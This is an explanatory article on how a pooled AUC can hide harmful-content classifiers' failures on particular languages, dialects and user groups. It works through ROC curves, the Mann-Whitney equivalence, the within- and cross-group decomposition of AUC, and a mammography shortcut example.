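# How a pooled AUC can hide the failures of harmful-content classifiers on particular languages, dialects and user groups

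## What harmful-content classifiers do and how they are scored

A harmful-content classifier is a program that gives a piece of text or an image a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. Social networks use classifiers to find hate speech and threats, news sites run them on comments, and AI companies run them on people's questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. The operator acts on an item when its score reaches a cut-off called the threshold.

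Developers test a classifier on items that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and often summarise the result as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. A pooled AUC is calculated over all the test items at once, regardless of language or author. A classifier can have a high pooled AUC and still work badly for a particular language, dialect or group of users.

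### From a post to a decision

Suppose a reader types "only an idiot would vote for this" under a news article on a site that uses Coral, commenting software for publishers. Coral sends the text to Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google, which returns a score of, say, 0.86. The site has set its threshold at 0.8, so Coral warns the reader and offers a chance to reword the comment. If the new version scores below the threshold, Coral publishes it. Otherwise, Coral holds it in a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. A comment that scores 0.3 is published immediately, without needing a moderator's review.

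The classifier supplies only the score, and the operator decides what to do with it. On Facebook and Instagram, one AI model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). OpenAI's free moderation service for developers returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm, along with a yes/no flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block.

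The right threshold depends partly on staffing. Perspective's developer notes, in a copy hosted by ModsysML, describe a site with few moderators that publishes every comment scoring below 0.9 and holds the rest for review. A large publisher might instead review every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. Platforms can also change thresholds for political reasons. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence" before they take content down (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). This means raising the threshold, which reduces wrongful removals but leaves more harmful posts up.

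### Toxicity scorers, platform models and guard models

Perspective API, the best-known toxicity scorer, is a service that websites call to score their own comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion calls a day, from over 1,000 partners in 18 languages. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

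Three to ten crowd workers read each comment in Perspective's training data, and the comment's label is the share of them who found it toxic. A score of 0.8 therefore means roughly that 80 percent of users would judge the text toxic, as *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets it. Before computing an AUC, someone has to decide whether a comment that six in ten raters found toxic counts as harmful or harmless.

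Large platforms build their own models. Meta's models automatically remove most violating posts and send other suspected violations to reviewers (Meta, *How technology detects violations*, 2023). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes newer systems that cover the languages of 98 percent of people online; the older ones covered about 80 languages. With these systems, people still make high-risk decisions, such as those on final appeals over disabled accounts. By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to company figures reported in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

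Guard models do a similar job for AI systems. An input guard scores the user's request before the chatbot receives it, and an output guard scores the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output guard, released in November, that gives each token of an answer (a word or a piece of one) a probability of being unsafe while the chatbot is still writing, so the operator can cut the answer off partway through.

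Guards that screen prompts also need thresholds. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes an input guard for Bangla that refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, marks it for review when the classifier is too uncertain, and otherwise lets it through. The guard has a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts and will accept more false alarms. Some operators chain several models together. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that flag content that may relate to topics such as biology or self-harm, and a slower reasoning model that then judges the flagged content against a written policy.

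### Counting the mistakes

This example uses 1,000 comments with known labels and a threshold of 0.8. The numbers are invented but not unusual. Harmful comments are called positive and harmless ones negative, as in medical testing.

| | Flagged (0.8 or more) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (positive) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless (negative) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

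Four quantities come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64 percent.

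The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. Even with a 5 percent false positive rate, more than a third of the flagged comments here (45 of 125) are harmless, because there were so many harmless comments overall.

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they stay the same if one row grows and the other doesn't. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on their relative sizes. Suppose the same 100 harmful comments now sit among 9,900 harmless ones. The classifier still catches 80 of the harmful comments, but with a false positive rate of 5 percent, it now wrongly flags 495 harmless ones. Its precision falls from 64 percent to 14 percent, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

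This matters for any result from a test set, because test sets tend to contain a high proportion of harmful items. In Hassan and Hossain's test set, 204 of 354 prompts (58 percent) were unsafe, presumably a far higher proportion than in ordinary chatbot traffic.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

There is nothing special about 0.8. The site could try other thresholds on the same 1,000 comments:

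| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 900) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 180 | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 450 | 98% | 50% | 18% |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from signal detection theory, joins the points made by plotting each row with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. A threshold above every score flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 moves the point almost straight up, because most of the comments with very high scores are harmful. At 0.8, recall is 80 percent and the false positive rate is 5 percent. The curve then flattens, because lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5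 catches 10 more harmful comments but flags 135 more harmless ones. At 0 the site flags everything, so the curve ends in the top right corner.

AUC is the area under that line, as a share of the whole square. With straight lines between the points, one can add it up strip by strip, multiplying each strip's width by its average height:

0.01 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.933

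So this classifier has an AUC of about 0.93. The last strip contributes 0.495, more than half of the total, but it covers only thresholds that no comment section would use, because they would flag at least half of all harmless comments.

The area also equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. In an example from Google's machine learning course, a spam classifier with an AUC of 1.0 always scores a spam email above a legitimate one, while one with an AUC of 0.5 does so half the time. Whether a particular email is flagged as spam still depends on the threshold.

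Developers have good reasons to like AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They don't know which threshold their customers will pick, and even one product can need several. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, tests its guard model at 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, developers can also use it to compare two models whose scores run on different scales. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence either, so adding ten times as many harmless comments of the same kind doesn't change it.

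Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, compared candidate models by AUC. On a public set of comments in six languages, including Spanish, Russian and Turkish, their larger model scored 0.937 and the baseline they treated as production-strength scored 0.910. Other papers then rely on figures like these. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective's models on their test sets as sufficient reason to use the models to sort documents.

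Google's course material recommends AUC for comparing models when the two classes are roughly balanced, and suggests the precision-recall curve when they aren't. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

Makers of guard models more often publish F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. In the example above, F1 is 0.71 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.49 at 0.5. One likely reason they prefer F1 is that some guards can output a verdict without a score. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, presents a guard that checks content against a written policy and returns "safe" or "unsafe", along with any rule the content broke. Verdicts without scores give only a single point on the plot, so there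 is no curve to measure the area under.

### Language, dialect, author and identity

Suppose a Muslim student writes a friendly comment in a regional dialect of Bangla about her Hindu neighbours. The comment belongs to several groups at once, and a classifier could fail on any of them.

Its language is Bangla. A language detector can usually establish this, but people mix languages in one sentence. Lees and colleagues built a separate test for mixed-language text, using comments with at least a quarter of their text in each of two or more languages.

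A prompt's dialect puts it in a much smaller group than its language does. Hassan and Hossain divide Bangla prompts into six written forms, including standard Bangla, Bangla in Latin letters, noisy informal spelling and regional dialect. The main remaining problem with their guard is that it refuses too many harmless prompts in dialect and in noisy spelling. A single figure for Bangla would average over all six forms.

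Perspective's models receive only the text of a comment, which need not reveal that its author is, for example, a Muslim, a woman or a student. This doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because people from different communities write differently. A model that over-flags a dialect will over-flag its speakers even if it never receives their ethnicity.

The comment mentions Hindus, a group its author does not belong to. Researchers can identify the mentioned group from the comment's words or from annotators' notes. This group is the easiest to confuse with the author's own. A classifier that tends to flag harmless comments containing the word "Muslim" affects everyone who writes about Muslims, including Muslims writing about themselves, whereas one that over-flags a dialect affects its speakers whatever they write about.

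Good overall results have hidden failures of this kind before. Perspective's toxicity model performed well on the test set when Jigsaw first evaluated it, and the team had also audited the raters' labels. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users still found the model flagged harmless comments containing identity terms.

Meta and its staff are now in a similar dispute. The company told the Guardian in November 2026 that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average, while its staff told the newspaper that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both could be true, since a gain on English posts can outweigh a loss on Amharic ones if there are enough English posts. An AUC over all items is also an average, though less obviously, so it can hide poor performance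 on any one of these groups.

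## AUC as the chance that a harmful item outranks a harmless one

Consider a test set of seven comments. Three are harmful, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four are harmless, with scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a harmful comment with a harmless one. Give a pair 1 point if the harmful comment has the higher score, half a point if the two scores are equal, and nothing otherwise:

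| | Harmless 0.6 | Harmless 0.4 | Harmless 0.2 | Harmless 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 10.5 |

The classifier earns 10.5 points out of 12, or 0.875, and the area under its ROC curve is also 0.875. This holds for any test set. With m harmful items and n harmless ones,

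AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻) = U / (m × n)

Here S⁺ is the score of a randomly drawn harmful item, S⁻ is the score of a randomly drawn harmless one, and U, the Mann-Whitney statistic, is the total number of points. The first equality also holds for a whole population of items, such as all the comments a site will ever receive, and U / (m × n) from a test set then estimates the population's AUC.

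Ties count as half a point so that a useless classifier doesn't get a high AUC. If a classifier gives every comment the same score, all its pairs are ties. Half points give it an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, whereas full points would give it a perfect 1.

Ties are common when scores are coarse. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example in which one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans made 2,958 pairs, of which 310 were ties. With each tie counted as half a point, the total was 2,642 points, or 0.893 per pair, which equals the area under the ROC curve drawn with straight lines between its points. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, because straight lines between a few points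 usually cut off a little of the area.

### Proof by counting strips

Gradually lowering the threshold from above the highest score traces the ROC curve. Each time the threshold reaches one of the m harmful comments, recall rises by 1/m and the curve goes up one step. Each time it reaches one of the n harmless comments, the false positive rate rises by 1/n and the curve moves one step to the right.

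Each step to the right represents one harmless comment and adds a strip of area under the curve. The strip is 1/n wide, and its height is the recall at that point, which is the share of harmful comments that score above that harmless comment. If k harmful comments score above it, the strip's area is k / (m × n). The total area is therefore the number of pairs in which the harmful comment scores higher, divided by m × n.

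When a harmful and a harmless comment have the same score, the threshold reaches both at once and the curve moves diagonally. The extra area under the diagonal is a triangle, half of a 1/*m* by 1/*n* rectangle, so the pair adds half a point. If *a* harmful comments and *b* harmless ones all share a score, the triangle adds *ab*/2 points, or half a point for each tied pair.

For the seven comments, the curve first goes up twice, at 0.9 and 0.7, to a recall of 2/3. Then come the four strips:

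| Threshold reaches | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/12 |
| 0.4 (tie) | 1/4 | 5/6 | 2.5/12 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/12 |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/12 |

These are the column totals from the table of pairs, divided by 12. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, cut the square the other way, into one strip for each item of the higher-scoring class. These strips correspond to the row totals, 4, 4 and 2.5, and add up to the same area.

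### Proof by change of variable

The second proof treats scores as continuous, so that ties have probability zero. Write R(t) = P(S⁺ > t) for recall at threshold t, and Q(t) = P(S⁻ > t) for the false positive rate. The area under the curve is the integral of recall over the false positive rate, as the latter runs from 0 to 1:

AUC = ∫ R dQ

Now replace the false positive rate with the threshold as the variable of integration. If g is the density of the harmless scores, then dQ = −g(t) dt. The minus sign disappears because the threshold falls as the false positive rate rises, so reversing the limits of integration cancels it:

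AUC = ∫ R(t) g(t) dt = P(S⁺ > S⁻)

To see why the last step holds, suppose we draw a harmless item at random and use its score as the threshold t. A random harmful item scores above t with probability R(t), and the integral averages this probability over all harmless items. If some scores do have positive probability, the curve has a sloping segment at each score that both classes share. The triangle under that segment has area ½ P(S⁺ = t) P(S⁻ = t), and these areas add up to the term for ties.

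Hanley and McNeil stress that the proof doesn't assume either distribution has a particular shape, such as a bell curve.

AUC is the average recall over thresholds placed at the scores of random harmless items, so it gives most weight to the thresholds where harmless items are densest. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, half of the harmless ones scored below 0.3, so thresholds in that range supplied more than half of the area.

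### A shortcut using ranks

Comparing every pair gets slow on large test sets. A test set with 10,000 harmful comments and 90,000 harmless ones has 900 million pairs. But U can be calculated from ranks, so sorting the 100,000 scores once is enough.

Rank all seven comments from lowest to highest, and give tied comments the average of the ranks they occupy:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
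|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The harmful comments' ranks add up to 3.5 + 6 + 7 = 16.5. Each rank counts the comment itself and the comments below it, both harmful and harmless. The harmful comments contribute 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the sum, or m(m + 1)/2 for m harmful comments. Subtracting 6 leaves U = 10.5, and 10.5 / 12 is again 0.875.

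The formula needs averaged ranks for tied items. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that it fails if tied items all take the best rank in their block. In this example, that would count the tie as a full point and raise the AUC to 0.917.

### History of the result

Mann and Whitney (1947) introduced the U statistic in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, before it was linked to ROC curves. They used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They ordered the values from both samples together and counted how often a value from one sample preceded a value from the other. They also gave exact probability tables for samples of up to eight each, and proved that U is approximately normal in large samples.

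They credited the chemist Frank Wilcoxon, who had published an equivalent rank-sum test for samples of equal size in 1945. At least six researchers or pairs of researchers, including the psychologist Leon Festinger, invented the test independently between 1945 and 1952, according to *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test* (Berry, Mielke and Johnston, 2012).

In research on perception, David Green and John Swets showed in 1966 that the area under the ROC curve equals the share of correct answers in a forced-choice experiment, where an observer gets two stimuli and must pick the one that contains a signal. Bamber (1975) then connected this probability with the Mann-Whitney statistic in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*.

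Hanley and McNeil brought the three ideas together for radiologists, and later papers often cite them for the equivalence. But they credited the equivalence to Green and Swets, and to Bamber, and described their own main contribution as a method for calculating how many cases a study needs.

### What changes AUC and what doesn't

AUC depends only on which item in each pair scores higher, so applying the same strictly increasing transformation to every score leaves the AUC unchanged. Squaring the seven scores turns the harmful ones into 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16 and the harmless ones into 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.875. Rounding can change the AUC because it can create new ties. Changing the scores of only some items, such as those in one language, can also change it by reordering those items relative to the rest.

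An operator would notice the squaring, because at a threshold of 0.65 the original scores flag two of the three harmful comments and the squared scores flag only one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that AUC is unaffected by the absolute values of scores, which threshold decisions depend on. A published AUC therefore does not help an operator choose a threshold or guarantee that the current one is good.

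Hand and Till relate AUC to the accuracy an operator should expect when the threshold is the score of an item drawn at random from the whole test set. At 10 percent prevalence, the expected share of items classified correctly is 0.41 + 0.18 × AUC. For the earlier 1,000 comments, with an AUC of 0.933, this is about 58 percent. At the site's actual threshold of 0.8, the classifier gets 93.5 percent right. AUC therefore determines average performance over a set of thresholds that nobody would use.

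AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, and we can also check this on the seven comments. If we add nine copies of each harmless comment, the share of harmful comments falls from 43 percent to 7 percent. There are now 120 pairs and 105 points, so the AUC is still 0.875. Precision does depend on prevalence. Average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve in one number, also did in the worked scenarios of *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026).

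This invariance holds only if the scores of harmful items and the scores of harmless items each keep the same distribution. Exact copies meet this condition, but new traffic often doesn't. Suppose the site instead adds 36 birthday greetings, all harmless and all scoring 0.05. Every harmful comment outranks every greeting, so the total rises to 118.5 points out of 120 and the AUC jumps to 0.99, even though the classifier is no better at sorting the original seven comments. Almost any classifier will get a high AUC on a test set padded with easy harmless items.

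AUC also gives every pair the same weight, whatever the comments contain. Ranking a death threat below a recipe lowers AUC by as much as ranking a mild insult below the same recipe. The size of the gap between the two scores makes no difference. AUC gives no extra weight to the top of the list, although a moderator with time for only 50 comments a day may never see the rest.

Harmful and harmless items can have very different score distributions even when the AUC is 0.5. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two bell curves with the same centre, one 30 times as wide as the other, and found an average AUC of 0.500. If harmful comments all scored near the middle and harmless ones were spread out on both sides, a moderator could find most of the harmful ones by looking in the middle, but no single threshold would separate the two groups well.

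### An average over pairs

Accuracy is an average over comments. At a given threshold, the classifier gets each comment right or wrong, and each counts once. AUC is an average over pairs of one harmful and one harmless comment, which changes both what is averaged and how much each comment counts.

Prati and Johari write AUC as an average over the harmful items, where each item's value is the share of harmless items it outranks. For the seven comments these shares are 4/4, 4/4 and 2.5/4, and their mean is 0.875. But a comment's contribution to AUC always depends on which other comments are in the test set. If the harmless comment scoring 0.6 is removed, the third share becomes 2.5/3, even though the harmful comment and its score are the same as before.

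Among the 1,000 comments, each of the 100 harmful ones belongs to 900 pairs, while each of the 900 harmless ones belongs to only 100. Misplacing one harmful comment can therefore lower the AUC nine times as much as misplacing one harmless comment. The pairs also overlap, so 90,000 pairs provide far less information than 90,000 independent observations would, which affects the margin of error.

AUC measures how well a classifier treats users even less directly, because it is calculated over pairs of comments. Someone who wrote 200 of the harmless comments appears in 200 times as many pairs as someone who wrote one. A person who writes only harmless comments mainly needs the classifier not to flag those comments, which depends on a threshold that AUC doesn't take into account. An AUC of 0.93 doesn't mean that the site treats 93 percent of its users, or 93 percent of their comments, correctly.

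A small group's share of the comments is much larger than the share of pairs in which both comments come from that group. Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful comments and 90 of the 900 harmless ones are in Bangla. Bangla then makes up 10 percent of the comments, but pairs of a harmful and a harmless Bangla comment make up only 1 percent of all pairs (10 × 90 = 900 of 90,000).

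## How a pooled AUC splits into pairs within and between groups

In the example where Bangla makes up 10 percent of the comments, only 1 percent of the pairs contain two Bangla comments, 18 percent contain one Bangla comment and one in another language, and 81 percent contain no Bangla. A pooled AUC therefore depends on how the classifier scores one language relative to another, as well as on how well it ranks comments within each language.

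### The decomposition

Take the seven comments from the earlier example, with harmful ones at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and harmless ones at 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the harmful comment at 0.4 and the harmless ones at 0.6 and 0.2 are in Bangla, and the other four are in English. The 12 pairs then fall into four blocks:

| Harmful comment | Harmless comment | Pairs | Points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
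| English | English | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| English | Bangla | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bangla | English | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Bangla | Bangla | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | All | 12 | 10.5 | 0.875 |

The classifier ranks the English comments perfectly and the Bangla ones no better than chance, but its pooled AUC is 0.875. The table's English–English and Bangla–Bangla rows give within-group AUCs. The two mixed rows give cross-group AUCs, which Kallus and Zhou (2019) named xAUCs in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*.

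Kallus and Zhou also proved that any pooled AUC splits up like this. Let p(a) be group a's share of all harmful items and q(b) group b's share of all harmless items. Let A(a, b) be the chance that a random harmful item from a outranks a random harmless item from b, with ties counting half. Then

AUC = Σ p(a) × q(b) × A(a, b)

where the sum runs over every choice of a and b, including those where a and b are the same group.

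To prove this, we draw one harmful and one harmless item independently at random. The harmful item comes from group a with probability p(a) and the harmless one from group b with probability q(b), so the probability of this combination is p(a) × q(b). Such a pair gets A(a, b) points on average. Multiplying this average by the combination's probability and summing over all combinations gives the average for a random pair, which is the pooled AUC. Kallus and Zhou leave out ties, but the argument also holds when ties get half a point.

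With two groups there are four terms. Writing p and q for group 1's shares of the harmful and harmless items,

AUC = pq × A(1, 1) + p(1 − q) × A(1, 2) + (1 − p)q × A(2, 1) + (1 − p)(1 − q) × A(2, 2)

The four weights add up to 1, so the pooled AUC lies between the smallest and the largest of the four AUCs. But it can be well above or below both within-group AUCs.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the same formula by sorting the pairs of a test set into blocks. They present it as the first formal decomposition of its kind, although Kallus and Zhou had published theirs six years earlier. They also contrast AUC with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between score and label. Because the Brier score is an average over items, a group with 5 percent of the items gets 5 percent of the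 weight, whereas the group's internal ranking gets 0.25 percent of the weight in a pooled AUC.

Rankings within groups carry less weight in the pooled AUC as the number of groups grows. In a test set with equal numbers of comments from each of 18 languages, the number Perspective covers, only one pair in 18 consists of comments in the same language. The other 94 percent of pairs compare comments across languages, a comparison that a moderator who reads only one language may never need to make.

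The formula requires every item to belong to exactly one group. Grouping by language mostly meets this requirement, but grouping by the identities a comment mentions doesn't, since one comment can mention both Hindus and Muslims. An analyst can instead split the comments into those that mention Muslims and those that don't, then do the same for each other identity.

### Dilution

Suppose that 5 percent of the harmful comments and 5 percent of the harmless ones are in Bangla. The classifier gives each Bangla comment a random score between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of whether it is harmful. In the other languages, it scores every harmless comment below 0.4 and every harmful one above 0.6.

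| Harmful comment | Harmless comment | Share of pairs | AUC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Other | 90.25% | 1 | 0.90250 |
| Other | Bangla | 4.75% | 1 | 0.04750 |
| Bangla | Other | 4.75% | 1 | 0.04750 |
| Bangla | Bangla | 0.25% | 0.5 | 0.00125 |
| All | All | 100% | | 0.99875 |

The pooled AUC is 0.99875 even though the classifier ranks Bangla comments no better than chance. If it ranked every harmful Bangla comment below every harmless Bangla comment, the pooled AUC would still be 0.9975.

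This example is extreme because the Bangla scores all fall between those of the harmless and harmful comments in other languages, so every cross-language pair is ranked correctly. A classifier that doesn't recognise harm in Bangla might instead score all Bangla comments like harmless comments in other languages. Harmful Bangla comments would then outscore harmless comments in other languages only half the time, and the pooled AUC would be 0.975. If all the Bangla comments scored below everything else, it would be 0.951. Pooled AUC is therefore better at revealing that a language's scores are too high or too low overall than that they are randomly ranked within a middle range. Even so, most readers would consider 0.951 a good result.

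Real score distributions overlap, and bell curves give a more realistic example. If harmful scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and harmless scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, then

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula holds because the difference between two independent bell-curve scores also follows a bell curve, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is positive.

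Let every standard deviation be 1. In the other languages, harmless comments average 0 and harmful ones 2.66. In Bangla, which now makes up 10 percent of each class, they average 1.07 and 1.81. (These scores aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, but AUC depends only on their order.) The four AUCs are:

| Harmful comment | Harmless comment | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Other | 81% | 0.97 |
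| Other | Bangla | 9% | 0.87 |
| Bangla | Other | 9% | 0.90 |
| Bangla | Bangla | 1% | 0.70 |

The pooled AUC is 0.952, which is 0.048 short of a perfect score. Misranked pairs of Bangla comments account for only 0.003 of that shortfall, and about half of it comes from ordinary mistakes in the other languages. Removing Bangla from the test set would raise the AUC only to 0.97.

### Inflation

A pooled AUC can also be higher than the AUC of every group in it. Imagine a classifier that only detects the language of a comment, scoring everything in language 1 at 0.9 and everything in language 2 at 0.1. Within each language all pairs are ties, so both within-group AUCs are 0.5. Now suppose language 1 has 80 percent of the harmful comments and 20 percent of the harmless ones. The pooled AUC is

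0.16 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.80

The 0.64 is the share of pairs in which the harmful comment is in language 1 and the harmless one is in language 2. This classifier ranks all of those pairs correctly. In general, a score that depends only on which of two groups an item belongs to has a pooled AUC of ½ + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the fractions of harmful and harmless items that belong to the higher-scoring group. This AUC is above ½, the level of chance, whenever harm is more common in that group than in the other.

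Among 100 harmful and 900 harmless comments, language 1 would have 80 harmful and 180 harmless ones, a prevalence of 31 percent. Language 2 would have 20 harmful and 720 harmless ones, a prevalence of under 3 percent. Developers can create such a difference by accident if they collect most of their harmful examples in one language and most of their harmless ones in another.

If the difference in prevalence is real, a comment's language carries some information about whether it is harmful. But a classifier that relies on language gives every harmless comment in language 1 a high score because of what other people wrote.

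In a real example, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer detector on scans from a US medical centre and a UK database, as described in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*. Its AUC was 0.945 on the combined test set, but only 0.838 on the US exams and 0.892 on the UK ones. Cancer was present in 0.9 percent of the US exams and 31.4 percent of the UK ones, because the UK database deliberately included extra cancers. The model had learned to give UK exams higher scores, whether or not they showed cancer.

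The test set contained 102 US cancers, 590 UK cancers, 11,491 cancer-free US exams and 1,290 cancer-free UK exams. These counts determine the weights:

| Exam with cancer | Cancer-free exam | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 76.7% | about 0.98 |
| US | US | 13.3% | 0.838 |
| UK | UK | 8.6% | 0.892 |
| US | UK | 1.5% | about 0.61 |

Tsue and colleagues report a difference of 0.367 between the two cross-group AUCs, and both values can be calculated from that difference and the pooled AUC. More than three quarters of the pairs consist of a UK exam with cancer and a healthy US exam, so the model could get them right partly by recognising the country. Tsue and colleagues also trained a separate model to tell US from UK images, and it reached an AUC of 0.954.

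They then tried to remove the shortcut. They first retrained the model with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both sources, and then also dropped diagnostic exams, which have a higher cancer rate than routine screening:

| Training | US AUC | UK AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced sources | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Balanced sources, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

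With each change, the model's AUC rose in both countries but its pooled AUC fell. A developer choosing by pooled AUC would have picked the original model, which had the lowest AUC in each country. The fall in pooled AUC is much clearer than the US improvement, which is uncertain because there were only 102 US cancers and the 95 percent intervals for the three US AUCs overlap.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison goes one way in every group and the other way in the pooled data. Tsue and colleagues also use the name for a single model whose pooled AUC exceeds the AUC of each part. They reproduced this in a simulation with two sets of bell-curve scores, each with an AUC of 0.7. Prevalence was 20 percent in the first set and 80 percent in the second, and they raised every score in the second set by eight standard deviations. The combined AUC was 0.85. For two sets of equal size, the decomposition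 gives a similar value, 0.32 × 0.7 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.864.

The paradox can arise without a trained model. Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025), in *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data*, scattered artificial points over a square, evenly within each half but more densely in one. They then used a location's horizontal coordinate as its score for how likely it was to contain a point. The AUC was 0.73 for the whole square but 0.47 and 0.50 for the halves. (The caption to their plots gives 0.67, 0.48 and 0.51, which show the same pattern.) The coordinate distinguishes the denser half from the sparser one but doesn't help predict where points fall within either half.

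### Deflation

Differences in score level can also make a pooled AUC too low to describe any group. Suppose two languages each supply half of the harmful comments and half of the harmless ones, and the classifier ranks both languages perfectly. But every comment in language 1, including the harmless ones, scores above every comment in language 2. Each of the four blocks has a quarter of the pairs, so

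AUC = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75

The zero is for harmful comments in language 2, which all score below the harmless comments in language 1.

A smaller score shift has a smaller effect. If scores follow bell curves and two equally large groups each have a within-group AUC of 0.90, a shift of one standard deviation between the groups gives cross-group AUCs of 0.98 and 0.72 and a pooled AUC of 0.87. The shift raises one cross-group AUC by less than it lowers the other, because pairs that are already mostly in the right order have little room to improve.

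Tsue and colleagues derive a formula that covers both inflation and deflation. Let two groups have bell-curve scores with standard deviation 1 and the same within-group AUC, Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the harmful and harmless means. Now add m to every score in group 1. The pooled AUC minus the within-group AUC is

p(1 − q) × [Φ((d + m)/√2) − Φ(d/√2)] + (1 − p)q × [Φ((d − m)/√2) − Φ(d/√2)]

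For positive m, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative. If group 1 has most of the harmful items and few of the harmless ones, the first term dominates and inflates the pooled AUC. If both groups have the same prevalence, then p = q and the brackets have equal weights. The pooled AUC can then only fall, provided the classifier is better than chance.

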